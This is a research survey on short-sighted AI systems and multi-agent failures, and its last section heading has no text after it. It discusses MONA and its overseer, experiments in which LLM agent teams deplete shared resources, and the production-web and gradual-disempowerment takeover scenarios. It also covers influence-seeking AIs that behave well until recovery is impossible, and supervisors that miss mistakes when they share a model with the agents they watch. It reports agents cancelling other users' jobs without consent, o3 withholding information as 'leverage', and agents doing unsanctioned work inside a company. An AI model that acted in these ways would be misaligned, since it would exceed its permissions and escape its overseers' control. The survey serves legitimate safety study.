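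### Far-reaching plans from myopic systems

In late 2021, alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed online about whether a myopic system could safely do work that matters over long periods. Hubinger was looking for a type of AI that pursues a goal defined only by its next action, such as a model that tries to output whatever a trustworthy group of people would output if they could think about a question for an enormously long time. This model could reason about distant consequences as well as any other system, but it would do so only to match the group's answer, and it would have no aim of its own that deception could serve.

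Yudkowsky objected that the work itself requires far-sightedness. His example was designing a molecular machine that has to function for days, which requires someone or something to choose steps for their distant effects. He thought the myopia of each component was as irrelevant as the fact that a computer's transistors contain no model of the future. Hubinger answered that he wanted a single powerful optimizer with a narrow goal, not a planner assembled from myopic parts.

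Other participants supported Yudkowsky, arguing that if a model imitates a process far-sighted enough to be useful, it will copy the dangers of that process along with its abilities. Hubinger replied that developers should choose a process that isn't deceptive. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an accurate enough copy in time, and thought that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be deadly. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like a trustworthy person isn't safe to scale up. His case depended on getting a model whose actual goal is to imitate, and he considered the remaining obstacles solvable.

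Their dispute leaves the argument for MONA partly intact. MONA explicitly relies on the overseer for foresight, so the system can only carry out plans whose steps the overseer can recognize as useful. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the hope of getting far-reaching, superhuman results without a far-sighted and possibly dangerous process somewhere. The power grid is a harmless example of part of his point. A one-period dispatch program can prepare for the evening if someone puts the right value on stored energy, but setting that value requires looking ahead.

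### What an overseer can know about thousands of agents

If every agent presses the button, each one after the first ends its episode with −9 points, gaining 1 from its own choice and losing 10 from its predecessor's. If none pressed, they would all have zero. Designers welcome pressing as a sign that an agent won't plot against them, yet each agent in the series harms the next, much like the dispatch runs that emptied the battery. An agent that is indifferent to the future has no motive to plot or to take care, because both depend on valuing what happens later.

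Training on shared work could have the same double effect. According to the March 2026 essay, developers will probably train several copies of a model on one codebase while rewarding each copy for its own part of the job. A copy that stopped to help another would lose reward, so training would discourage it from helping. This would weaken the loyalty between copies that makes scheming dangerous, but also make copies less considerate of the next agent's work.

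In MONA, concern for later consequences has to come from the overseer. An overseer who understands the button can give pressing it an approval of −10. Pressing then scores −9 and refraining scores zero, so a fully myopic agent refrains. But the button no longer works as a test, because an observer who sees the agent refrain can't tell whether it is following the overseer or cooperating with itself across time.

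The only experiment by Farquhar and colleagues with more than one learning agent was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this because its agents learned from one auction at a time. The MONA agents bid up to their limits, but the ordinary agents eventually did too, after trying several ways of coordinating, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The experiment also tested only whether myopia stops agents from cooperating against the designers' wishes, not whether an overseer can make them consider one another.

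Doing so would be much harder with many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents can each earn 1 point by drawing on a shared reserve that can cover 600 draws. If more than 600 agents draw, all 1,000 lose 10 points each. The 300th draw does no harm, while the 601st makes the group lose 10,000 points in total, yet the two may look identical to an overseer who sees only one agent's task. Approving every draw leaves each agent with −9 points, as with the button, and refusing every draw wastes the reserve.

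An overseer who gives the same answer to identical requests can't do better than zero here. Approving each request with probability one half would work well, since about 500 agents would draw on the reserve and the number would almost never exceed 600. But the overseer has to know the size of the reserve and how many agents want to use it. A grid operator has roughly this information about its own system, but a company that supervises its own AI agents may not know how many agents other companies are running or what their overseers are approving.

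It would help for the overseer to use current measurements, which MONA allows. For example, it can check how full the reserve is before judging a draw, without looking at what the draw later causes. It is harder to learn which kinds of steps do damage when many agents take them, because people often discover such damage only after it has happened. If developers automatically retrain the overseer on the results that followed earlier steps, its approval becomes an estimate of the continuation value, the same quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. The overseer would then be better informed about collective harm, but the agents could again learn high-scoring hacks that nobody understands.

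## Language-model agents that share a resource or a job

Language-model agents are programs that use a model such as Claude or GPT to carry out tasks. Several agents may share a computing budget or write parts of the same software, and experiments have repeatedly found that such groups do worse than a single agent. This could be because the agents don't plan far enough ahead, because each serves only its own user, or because each does its own part while nobody takes responsibility for the whole. Only the first of these is myopia, and planning further ahead wouldn't fix the other two.

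### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, then sees what the others caught and can talk to them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

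Five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons each over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight let the resource collapse in every run, in under two months on average. The best model, GPT-4o, kept it going for 12 months in 53% of runs.

*Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the simulation, describes each agent's instructions as maximizing its harvest over the long run. So although this looks like myopia, the agents had a reason to consider next month's fish, which myopic optimizers lack. They often failed to predict how many fish there would be. When Piatti and colleagues had models choose a catch without any group discussion, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and a model's score on this test was strongly correlated with how long its groups survived.

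Survival time rose by an average of four months when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory telling it that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This follows a test from moral philosophy, which is to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But the stated amount is the sustainable catch, so the improvement may come as much from better arithmetic as from moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* omits the sentence because it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves.

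Among the four models with survival rates above 10%, overuse rose by 22% when agents couldn't communicate. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

### Newer models in the same lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishing game, where an agent needs 7 tons a round to stay in. With plenty of fish, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, 20% did.

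The failures under scarcity are weak evidence that the agents were short-sighted. The shrunken lake yields at most 28 tons a round and five agents need 35, so even perfect planners would have to build up savings early or lose a member. Rehm also let agents write rules and vote on them. They often proposed removing a named member but passed only 1.6% of those proposals, and the targeted member almost never voted in favor. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs that lasted to the end without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, so poor planning was probably part of the problem, but starting with a shared store of 100 tons produced the same increase.

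One of Rehm's voting experiments varied when a harm would occur. A law that immediately removed an unnamed agent passed 15% of the time, while one that delayed the removal until a future crisis passed 55% of the time. The voters may have been discounting later harm, but an agent that gave the future full weight could also prefer the delayed version, because the crisis might never come.

More reasoning does not reliably make agents more restrained. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation in games where players contribute to a common fund, while traditional models did better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which tested agents that could help each other without giving anything up, OpenAI's o3 repeatedly described its information as "leverage". An agent that withholds information so it can bargain with it later is planning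 ahead, but only for its own benefit.

### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. They tested up to five recent models on 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for something limited. They ran each scenario with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, and with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

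| What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Testing machines before a software release | Value of changes included, compared with the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

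In the remaining setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or made a group booking in which one user had a special request. Across the models tested, the coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

One of the computing scenarios shows how a group can waste almost all of a shared budget. Four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but the night's budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, they all run at once and use up the budget in a little over five hours, with each job only about a third done. To avoid this, someone has to cancel roughly two thirds of the work early. One researcher's jobs are for a launch review on Monday, and another says hers can wait until Friday, so the second researcher's jobs are the obvious ones to cancel first.

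As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

A short horizon probably doesn't explain the gap. The coordinator ran on the same model with the same deadline, so an inability to plan through the night would have hurt its results too. A short horizon may explain part of the 36% of possible value that the Opus 5 coordinator lost.

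Self-interest doesn't neatly explain the agents' behavior either. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, probably because at least one agent was reducing the workload.

The best-supported explanation is that nobody took charge of the budget. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. With four or eight users, teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value outscored the coordinator. That comparison is uneven, because the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone, while the lead was told to spend the budget where it did the most good.

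In the software-release setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the release manager's priorities. They had lacked information about other people's work, which a longer planning window wouldn't have supplied.

In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded 57% of the time and its coordinator 93% when the facts about a patient's urgency were spread over several calls. When a single call provided all the facts, the team succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%, so scattered information explains most of the original gap. Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by at least 12 points whether the facts came in one call or several. The team often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Unlike in GovSim, messages could lower performance, and Opus 5's teams did 11.5 points better without them.

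The personal assistant that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule. The mistake need not come from short-sightedness, since an agent that planned a year ahead would also make it if the message hadn't reached its context.

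### Problems that fall between assigned tasks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) removed the conflict between users by giving the whole team of agents one job. It built on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that agent teams served business goals better than single agents did but were less aligned.

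In one task, a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient, but it couldn't meet both targets. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge cost 500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would still cost an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents had to choose between staying within the cost limit and catching enough cases, and the instructions said that a missed case was fatal.

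Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how its model does alone, or from how a team does on another task.

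Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed patients being missed, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. In a statistical analysis, these behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task and a statistically insignificant 16% on the recommender. Even the 84% figure doesn't prove that these behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers controlled how each team was organized but only observed whether its agents tested and fixed things.

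Users often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent that rewrites others' work can also do damage. But on these teams, no one was assigned to make sure the complete program was safe.

Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, having them review it specifically for safety, and making every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two newest models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the recommender task, it brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind.

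The researchers also tested agents on ten consulting proposals, on subjects from waste management to evading sanctions. A grading model scored proposals from Opus 4.1 teams as less ethical than those from a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's. For most other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller even without the ethics lead.

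These harms depended little on how far ahead the agents planned. They appeared in the finished program or proposal, not in a depleted resource left for later decisions. A coding agent with a longer horizon and the same narrow assignment would still have had little reason to test the other agents' work.

### Identical agents that crowd together

Agents can also waste a resource because they all reason the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send jobs to two simulated servers, A and B. In one test, nine jobs remained before the last round, when A could process six and B two. The agents had just learned that A was working again after a failure. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and were given a note explaining that such a recovery would last, they sent all nine jobs to A every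 time, so three jobs missed the deadline while B sat idle.

There were no later rounds, so planning further ahead couldn't have helped. Self-interest would have helped if the agents had predicted one another, because with eight others at A, a ninth agent had a two in three chance of succeeding there and was certain to succeed at B. The pricing programs that ran matching experiments had a similar problem, and a similar remedy worked here. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and groups running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out and completed more jobs.

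### How to test the horizon alone

None of these experiments changed only the agents' horizon. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes the closest one, a 2025 study by Nguyen and co-authors in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than myopic ones. But prompting an agent to think about consequences can improve its predictions as well as change how much weight it gives those consequences.

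The GovSim lake would suit a cleaner test. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons next month, so an agent whose score counts everyone's catch should leave it there if its discount factor *γ* is above one half. An agent that counts only its own catch can expect about a fifth of those two tons, or 0.4, and no amount of patience makes that worth giving up one ton today. It has a reason to hold back only if the others would retaliate. Suppose they would respond to overfishing by emptying the lake. The agent can take 60 tons once, while the others take their usual 10 each, or it can take 10 a month indefinitely. Restraint pays if

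*10/(1 − γ) ≥ 60*

which means that *γ* must be at least five sixths. The table shows what an agent that calculates correctly would do.

| | Score counts everyone's catch | Score counts only its own catch |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 0 | Empties the lake | Empties the lake |
| *γ* = 0.9 | Preserves the lake | Preserves it only if others would retaliate |

An experiment that varies only the horizon would compare the two cells in a single column. *Kant-Q* (2026) fills in one of the four cells. It trained simple learning programs on the fishery with *γ* = 0.9 and a reward based on the total catch, and the lake survived all 12 months. Repeating that training at several lower values of *γ* would take little compute.

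With language models, the researchers would change one sentence of the instructions, telling an agent to maximize its catch over the current month, the next three months or the next twelve. Every agent would get the same explanation of how fish reproduce and would have to predict next month's stock correctly before choosing its catch, which would rule out bad arithmetic. In a further version, one agent would control all five boats, so that responsibility would not be divided. The main difficulty is that a model may not follow an instruction to ignore the future, so the researchers would also have to check whether its choices matched the period they had set.

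### Short horizons between tasks

By 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Doing so takes planning over many steps, so the five-minute dispatch program is a poor model of how an agent works within a task. A short horizon is more likely to matter between tasks and between users, when an agent finishes its job and leaves a depleted budget or badly organized code for whoever comes next.

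The experiments could hardly have detected this. In the computing scenarios, the night ended at nine in the morning and unspent tokens were worth nothing, so using them all by then was correct. A better test would make one budget last a week and assign new agents each night. It could also include agents trained with MONA, which rewards one step at a time, since none of these studies compared such agents with ordinary ones.

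### From simulations to real deployments

The settings in *Worse Together* are realistic, since people already share computing clusters, software release queues and group food orders. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that requests would conflict, and the sepsis team could not meet both of its goals. The failure rates therefore don't indicate how often real teams fail. The simulated cluster also let any agent cancel any job. An operator could limit the damage from an agent that does nothing by giving each user a fixed quota.

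Small changes in presentation can matter more than the features researchers mean to study. In another of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, the share of Haiku 5.5 agents that tried the recovered server rose from 1% to 99% when the status report gave the same capacities in a more detailed layout. In Rehm's scarcest lake, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Results this sensitive to wording may not carry over to a product with different prompts.

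The remedies may be harder to transfer than the failures. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own team of agents, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared systems often arise without anyone designing them, so no one has the authority to appoint one. Real agents may also coordinate far more than the passive teams in the computing scenarios did. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner about swarms of agents that had been doing unsanctioned work inside OpenAI. Klein remarked that the agents had posted hundreds of thousands of messages to one another without asking the staff whether they wanted this.

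## The argument that an automated economy could fail in the same way

A national economy is also a shared system that no one designed or runs. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a network of automated companies that each serve their customers well but together use up what people need to live. He called this network a production web.

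The story is hypothetical, and the real incidents were far smaller and ended in recovery. California's batteries recharged, Spain and Portugal restored power within a day, and American stocks regained most of their losses within minutes. Incidents like these would grow into a permanent catastrophe only if an automated economy kept doing damage and everyone who might stop it failed.

### The production web

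Critch's story starts with software that helps managers run their companies and soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another, until together they can produce everything they need. Software and robots replace most of their workers within a few years, and people get plenty of cheap goods. The companies then abandon human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records that would have shown what the companies were doing.

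By the time people agree that the companies threaten them, daily life depends on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story in several ways. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the strict ones relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, in which the others keep going if one person wanders off, and that person catches up.

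Most of the steps need competition or a narrow objective, and few need short-sightedness.

| Step | What drives it | Would longer horizons prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hand decisions to software | Rivals that do so earn more | No, since a patient company also wants to survive |
| Automated companies trade mostly with each other | Faster deals | No |
| Countries relax their rules | Fear of losing business to other countries | Partly, but each country still gains by relaxing its rules alone |
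| People accept the companies' growing power | Cheap goods now, uncertain harm later | Quite possibly |
| Companies fortify their facilities | Protection against future threats | No, since this takes planning |
| Companies use up farmland, water and oxygen | An objective that leaves out human needs | No, unless the companies would suffer too |

In the fastest version of the story, the companies' foresight is part of the danger. The companies are programs that broker deals for a digital currency, and they give people free houses, cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Three of the programs later divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a conflict, and fortify their shares in case one happens anyway. A program that considered only today's earnings would have no reason to do these things.

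As in the simulated fishery, patience alone wouldn't protect a shared resource, but making companies pay for the damage could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies depend on the same river. One of them can gain $1 million by polluting it, which will cost the group $100 million next year. Its own share of that loss is only $100,000, so it pollutes even if it values next year as much as this one. If a court will make it pay for all the damage next year, it stops polluting as long as its discount factor *γ* is above 0.01. A completely myopic company would ignore next year's bill but respond to a fee it had to pay immediately.

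Prices and law can therefore make even short-sighted companies account for later harm, which is a good reason to doubt the story. Critch answers that these institutions would weaken as the companies grew. Regulators can't charge for damage they can't trace, and countries with strict rules lose business. American-style competition law would also do little, because its main test is how well consumers do, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices.

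### Would obedient companies do this?

In the online discussion of Critch's essay, Paul Christiano asked why the companies would maximize production at all. He argued that a company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could be just as automated and trade in the same network, and he saw no reason for it to use its resources against its own shareholders. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people they serve want, and he thought that solving it for individual systems would be enough to prevent this particular catastrophe.

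Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that each company might be obedient enough for people to keep it running while the network worked against them. The river example partly supports him, since companies that obey their owners can still ruin something they share. But another participant argued that sufficiently capable, obedient AI systems could help their owners negotiate limits.

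Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to put a company out of business. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their wealth each period, while one spends more on people and reinvests 95%. After *n* periods, its wealth relative to the others has changed by a factor of

*(0.95/0.99)ⁿ*

If the economy doubles every period, it grows 10,000-fold in about 13 periods, and the factor is then about 0.58. Christiano used the same two rates and estimated that the company would lose about half its share. That is a serious loss, but the company would still be thousands of times richer than when it began.

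Critch expected the pressure to be stronger. He argued that if ruthless companies made one country more productive, a rival country would copy them to keep up, and such companies would spread through both. Christiano asked why ruthless companies would be more productive, and why they would cooperate across borders when a company that gives its discoveries to competitors loses money. Critch didn't give a concrete mechanism in reply, so Christiano has the better argument about the size of the advantage. But his calculation assumes that people's property stays secure, and a 58% share is worth little to owners who can't defend it.

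A reviewer of Critch's essay raised the simpler objection that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can refuse to accept changes. This would slow the process down and give people more time to react.

### Losing control without a crash

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) also describes a slow failure. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime, and poorly on goals like actually preventing crime. As AI makes trial and error much more powerful, police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. People would notice and correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without using the same kind of trial and error.

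Short-sightedness matters more here than in the production web, because quick feedback determines which goals get pursued. But a longer horizon would help only if someone could measure the right thing over that period.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Pay for human work makes up about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. States need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI replaced workers and soldiers, states might come to resemble those funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. People might stay rich while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, or become unable to afford land, energy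 and food, which it calls absolute disempowerment.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The government would have the same leverage over them whether it planned fifty years ahead or only to the next election.

Foresight can speed up the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. Each decision is sensible, but together they leave fewer people who could do the work if the AI failed.

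Losses of control like these could take years, whereas *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* deals with sudden instability. When many agents adapt to one another, their behavior can cycle, become chaotic, or change abruptly after a small disturbance, such as the arrival of a few new agents. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) describes a related problem called accidental steering, in which individually useful actions combine to push a system into a state where those actions do harm.

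*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a seller that cuts its price slightly. A large population of shopping agents switches to that seller at once, the seller responds, and the agents all react to its response. High-frequency traders already produce loops like this, and AI agents could spread them to ordinary commerce.

The argument for catastrophe relies on the slow loss of human influence, because sudden instability alone does not make damage permanent. Losing that influence would leave fewer people able to repair the damage after a crash.

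### Who ends a failure

People often ended the earlier failures by intervening from outside. California's operators overrode the dispatch software, and households cut their electricity use when the state asked. A bookseller noticed the $23 million price. But the five-second halt that preceded the 2010 market recovery was automatic, so Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) goes too far in claiming that all existing governance assumes human decision-makers at critical points.

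A rescuer has to be independent of whatever went wrong and have something in reserve, such as money or the authority to cancel trades. It doesn't have to be slow or human, so a computer program can be a patient investor as long as it still has cash and doesn't sell for the same reason as everyone else.

Independence is hard to preserve if the rescuer runs on the same AI model as the agents it supervises. Let *p* be the chance that the agents make a serious mistake on a given day, *q* the chance that the supervisor misses a mistake for reasons of its own, and *ρ* the share of mistakes that both make because they share a model. The chance of an undetected mistake is

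*p · [ρ + (1 − ρ) · q]*

When *p* and *q* are both 1%, a fully independent supervisor lets a mistake through on one day in 10,000. If half of the mistakes are shared, that rises to about one day in 200. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that shared mistakes are hard to spot, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion and the system appears to be working.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), a column on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional cascade of failures in 2028. A bug at one internet provider causes companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Governments and exchanges have to close all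 markets while human technicians restore order. The story takes the availability of these technicians for granted. If agents that needed the same cloud services had replaced them, the outage would have disabled those agents too.

People might also be unable to take back control because too much depends on the agents. Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if the world delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change. In one of Critch's versions, people ask governments to shut the companies down, but a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

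Some losses would be permanent even if people regained control. A battery can recharge the next day and an exchange can cancel trades, but deaths are irreversible and ruined farmland may take generations to recover. A society that lost its engineering skills could train new engineers if it still had teachers and a few years to spare. It's less clear how citizens would regain influence over a state that no longer needed their work, taxes or military service.

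### Do small failures lead to repairs?

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the opposition and conflict that would probably change the outcome. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and organize against it, so a trend can slow, split or reverse.

This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance and explain why each might fail. But their conclusion depends on how strong the resistance would be, and they don't estimate that. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

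People do respond to real incidents, but their repairs are sometimes incomplete or slower than the growth of the problem. American exchanges extended trading pauses to individual stocks soon after the 2010 crash. California fixed the software fault that had kept some batteries from charging, but its five-minute program still covered only the next 65 minutes in 2025. In Virginia, data centers removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once in 2024. An investigation and a formal recommendation to grid companies followed, but a similar event in 2026 removed 3,800 megawatts.

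Christiano's 2019 essay adds that if people fix every small failure quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a thorough solution.

That matters most if some AI systems plan far ahead. Christiano worried that training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good behavior earns them more of it. They would have a reason to behave well until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster made recovery impossible, and then stop. Automated defenses against them might have the same flaw. This danger requires foresight, and one reader of Critch's essay thought that problems like it made up most of the risk and that stories about competition distracted from them.

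### Rules for markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose keeping agents' markets partly separate from the human economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage elsewhere. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, the safeguards would have to be in place beforehand. Complete separation would make the markets useless, and no single company or government can decide how separate they are.

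The proposal suits sudden crashes better than a slow loss of control. A network that builds houses and grows food can't be very separate from human life. A special currency could also hide what the agents are doing, as it does in Critch's story, unless regulators can read the records. A column on Schneier's site proposes giving every agent a universal ID, which would help with this, and having AI companies test how different models behave together and publish the results.

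*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests forcing agents to pause or return to an earlier strategy when their behavior crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit how much agents can learn at once, or charge for access when too many are interacting. An immediate charge would work even on myopic agents. A pause helps only if someone can use the time to respond, and Brookings warns that more capable agents might learn to do harm without triggering the pause.

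Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country may fall behind if it is the only one to adopt strict rules. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Estimates of the risk are personal judgments. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control involving several competing groups, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch gives a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant suspected that people would lose track of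 millions of interacting agents. Another thought that such interactions mostly make other risks worse.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Increases in these measures would indicate growing dependence, but not whether people could still reverse it. A bank or power company could test that directly by switching off its AI agents for a day each year and having staff take over. The estimated risk should rise if each exercise takes longer or goes worse than the last, and fall if staff keep managing without much trouble.

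Competition between countries offers another test. In Critch's story, countries that require human oversight lose business until they drop the requirement. If they keep their share of trade for many years while automation spreads, Christiano's view that protecting people costs little becomes more likely. Records of failures at different companies would also be useful evidence. If agents from different suppliers tend to make the same mistakes on the same days, and their automated supervisors miss them, there are fewer independent rescuers than there appear to be.

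## What the cases share and where they differ

In nearly all of these cases, automated decisions that were each reasonable by their own criteria combined to cause harm. The cases differ in how much of that harm a longer planning horizon would have prevented.

| Case | What carried over | Who ignored it | Many reacted alike? | Speed | How it ended | How much myopia explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
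| Ramp shortages in five-minute dispatch | Each plant's output | One-period dispatch program | No | Minutes | Backup plants and neighboring grids filled the gap | Most of the two-plant example, little of June 25, 2019 |
| California's batteries, 2022 | Stored energy | Dispatch program with a window of about an hour | Yes | Hours | Operators and households stepped in | Probably a lot, but nobody has measured it |
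| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Voltage and disconnected equipment | Power plants and, in part, the grid operator | Yes | Seconds | Total collapse | Little |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | The price and the unsold contracts | The selling program | Yes | Minutes | A five-second halt, then recovery | Much of the program's part, less of the traders' |
| Crypto crash, 2025 | Prices and traders' deposits | Liquidation engines | Yes | Minutes | Exchanges closed about 19 billion dollars of positions | Unclear |
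| Pricing programs that retaliate | Memory of past prices | Nobody | Yes | Months or years | Prices stayed high | None, since foresight causes the harm |
| Pricing programs that learn badly | Profit estimates | Programs that stopped trying other prices | Yes | Varies | Prices stayed high | Some |
| The 23-million-dollar book | The rival's last price | Both sellers' rules | Yes | Days | A seller noticed | Little |
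| Blocked camera in the MONA experiments | The position of a box | Nobody | No | A few moves | A one-step horizon removed the behavior | None |
| Simulated fishery | Fish | Agents that misjudged regrowth | Yes | Months | Most models emptied the lake | Unclear, because many agents miscalculated |
| Shared computing budget | Unspent tokens | Agents that left the problem to others | Yes | Hours | The budget ran out before the jobs finished | Little |
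| Production web (hypothetical) | Land, water and human influence | Automated companies | Yes | Years | Extinction | Little |

Short-sightedness explains the most in cases where the later harm worked against the same party's goals. California's dispatch program was supposed to minimize costs for the whole grid, and the mutual fund still owned the contracts whose price its program was pushing down. In the fast cascades, the harm fell mostly on others, and a better forecast could have made each component act sooner.

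In almost every row, many components also react in the same way. This may partly be a selection effect, because people rarely investigate cases where many programs act alike and cause no harm.

### When a short-sighted choice is also the best one

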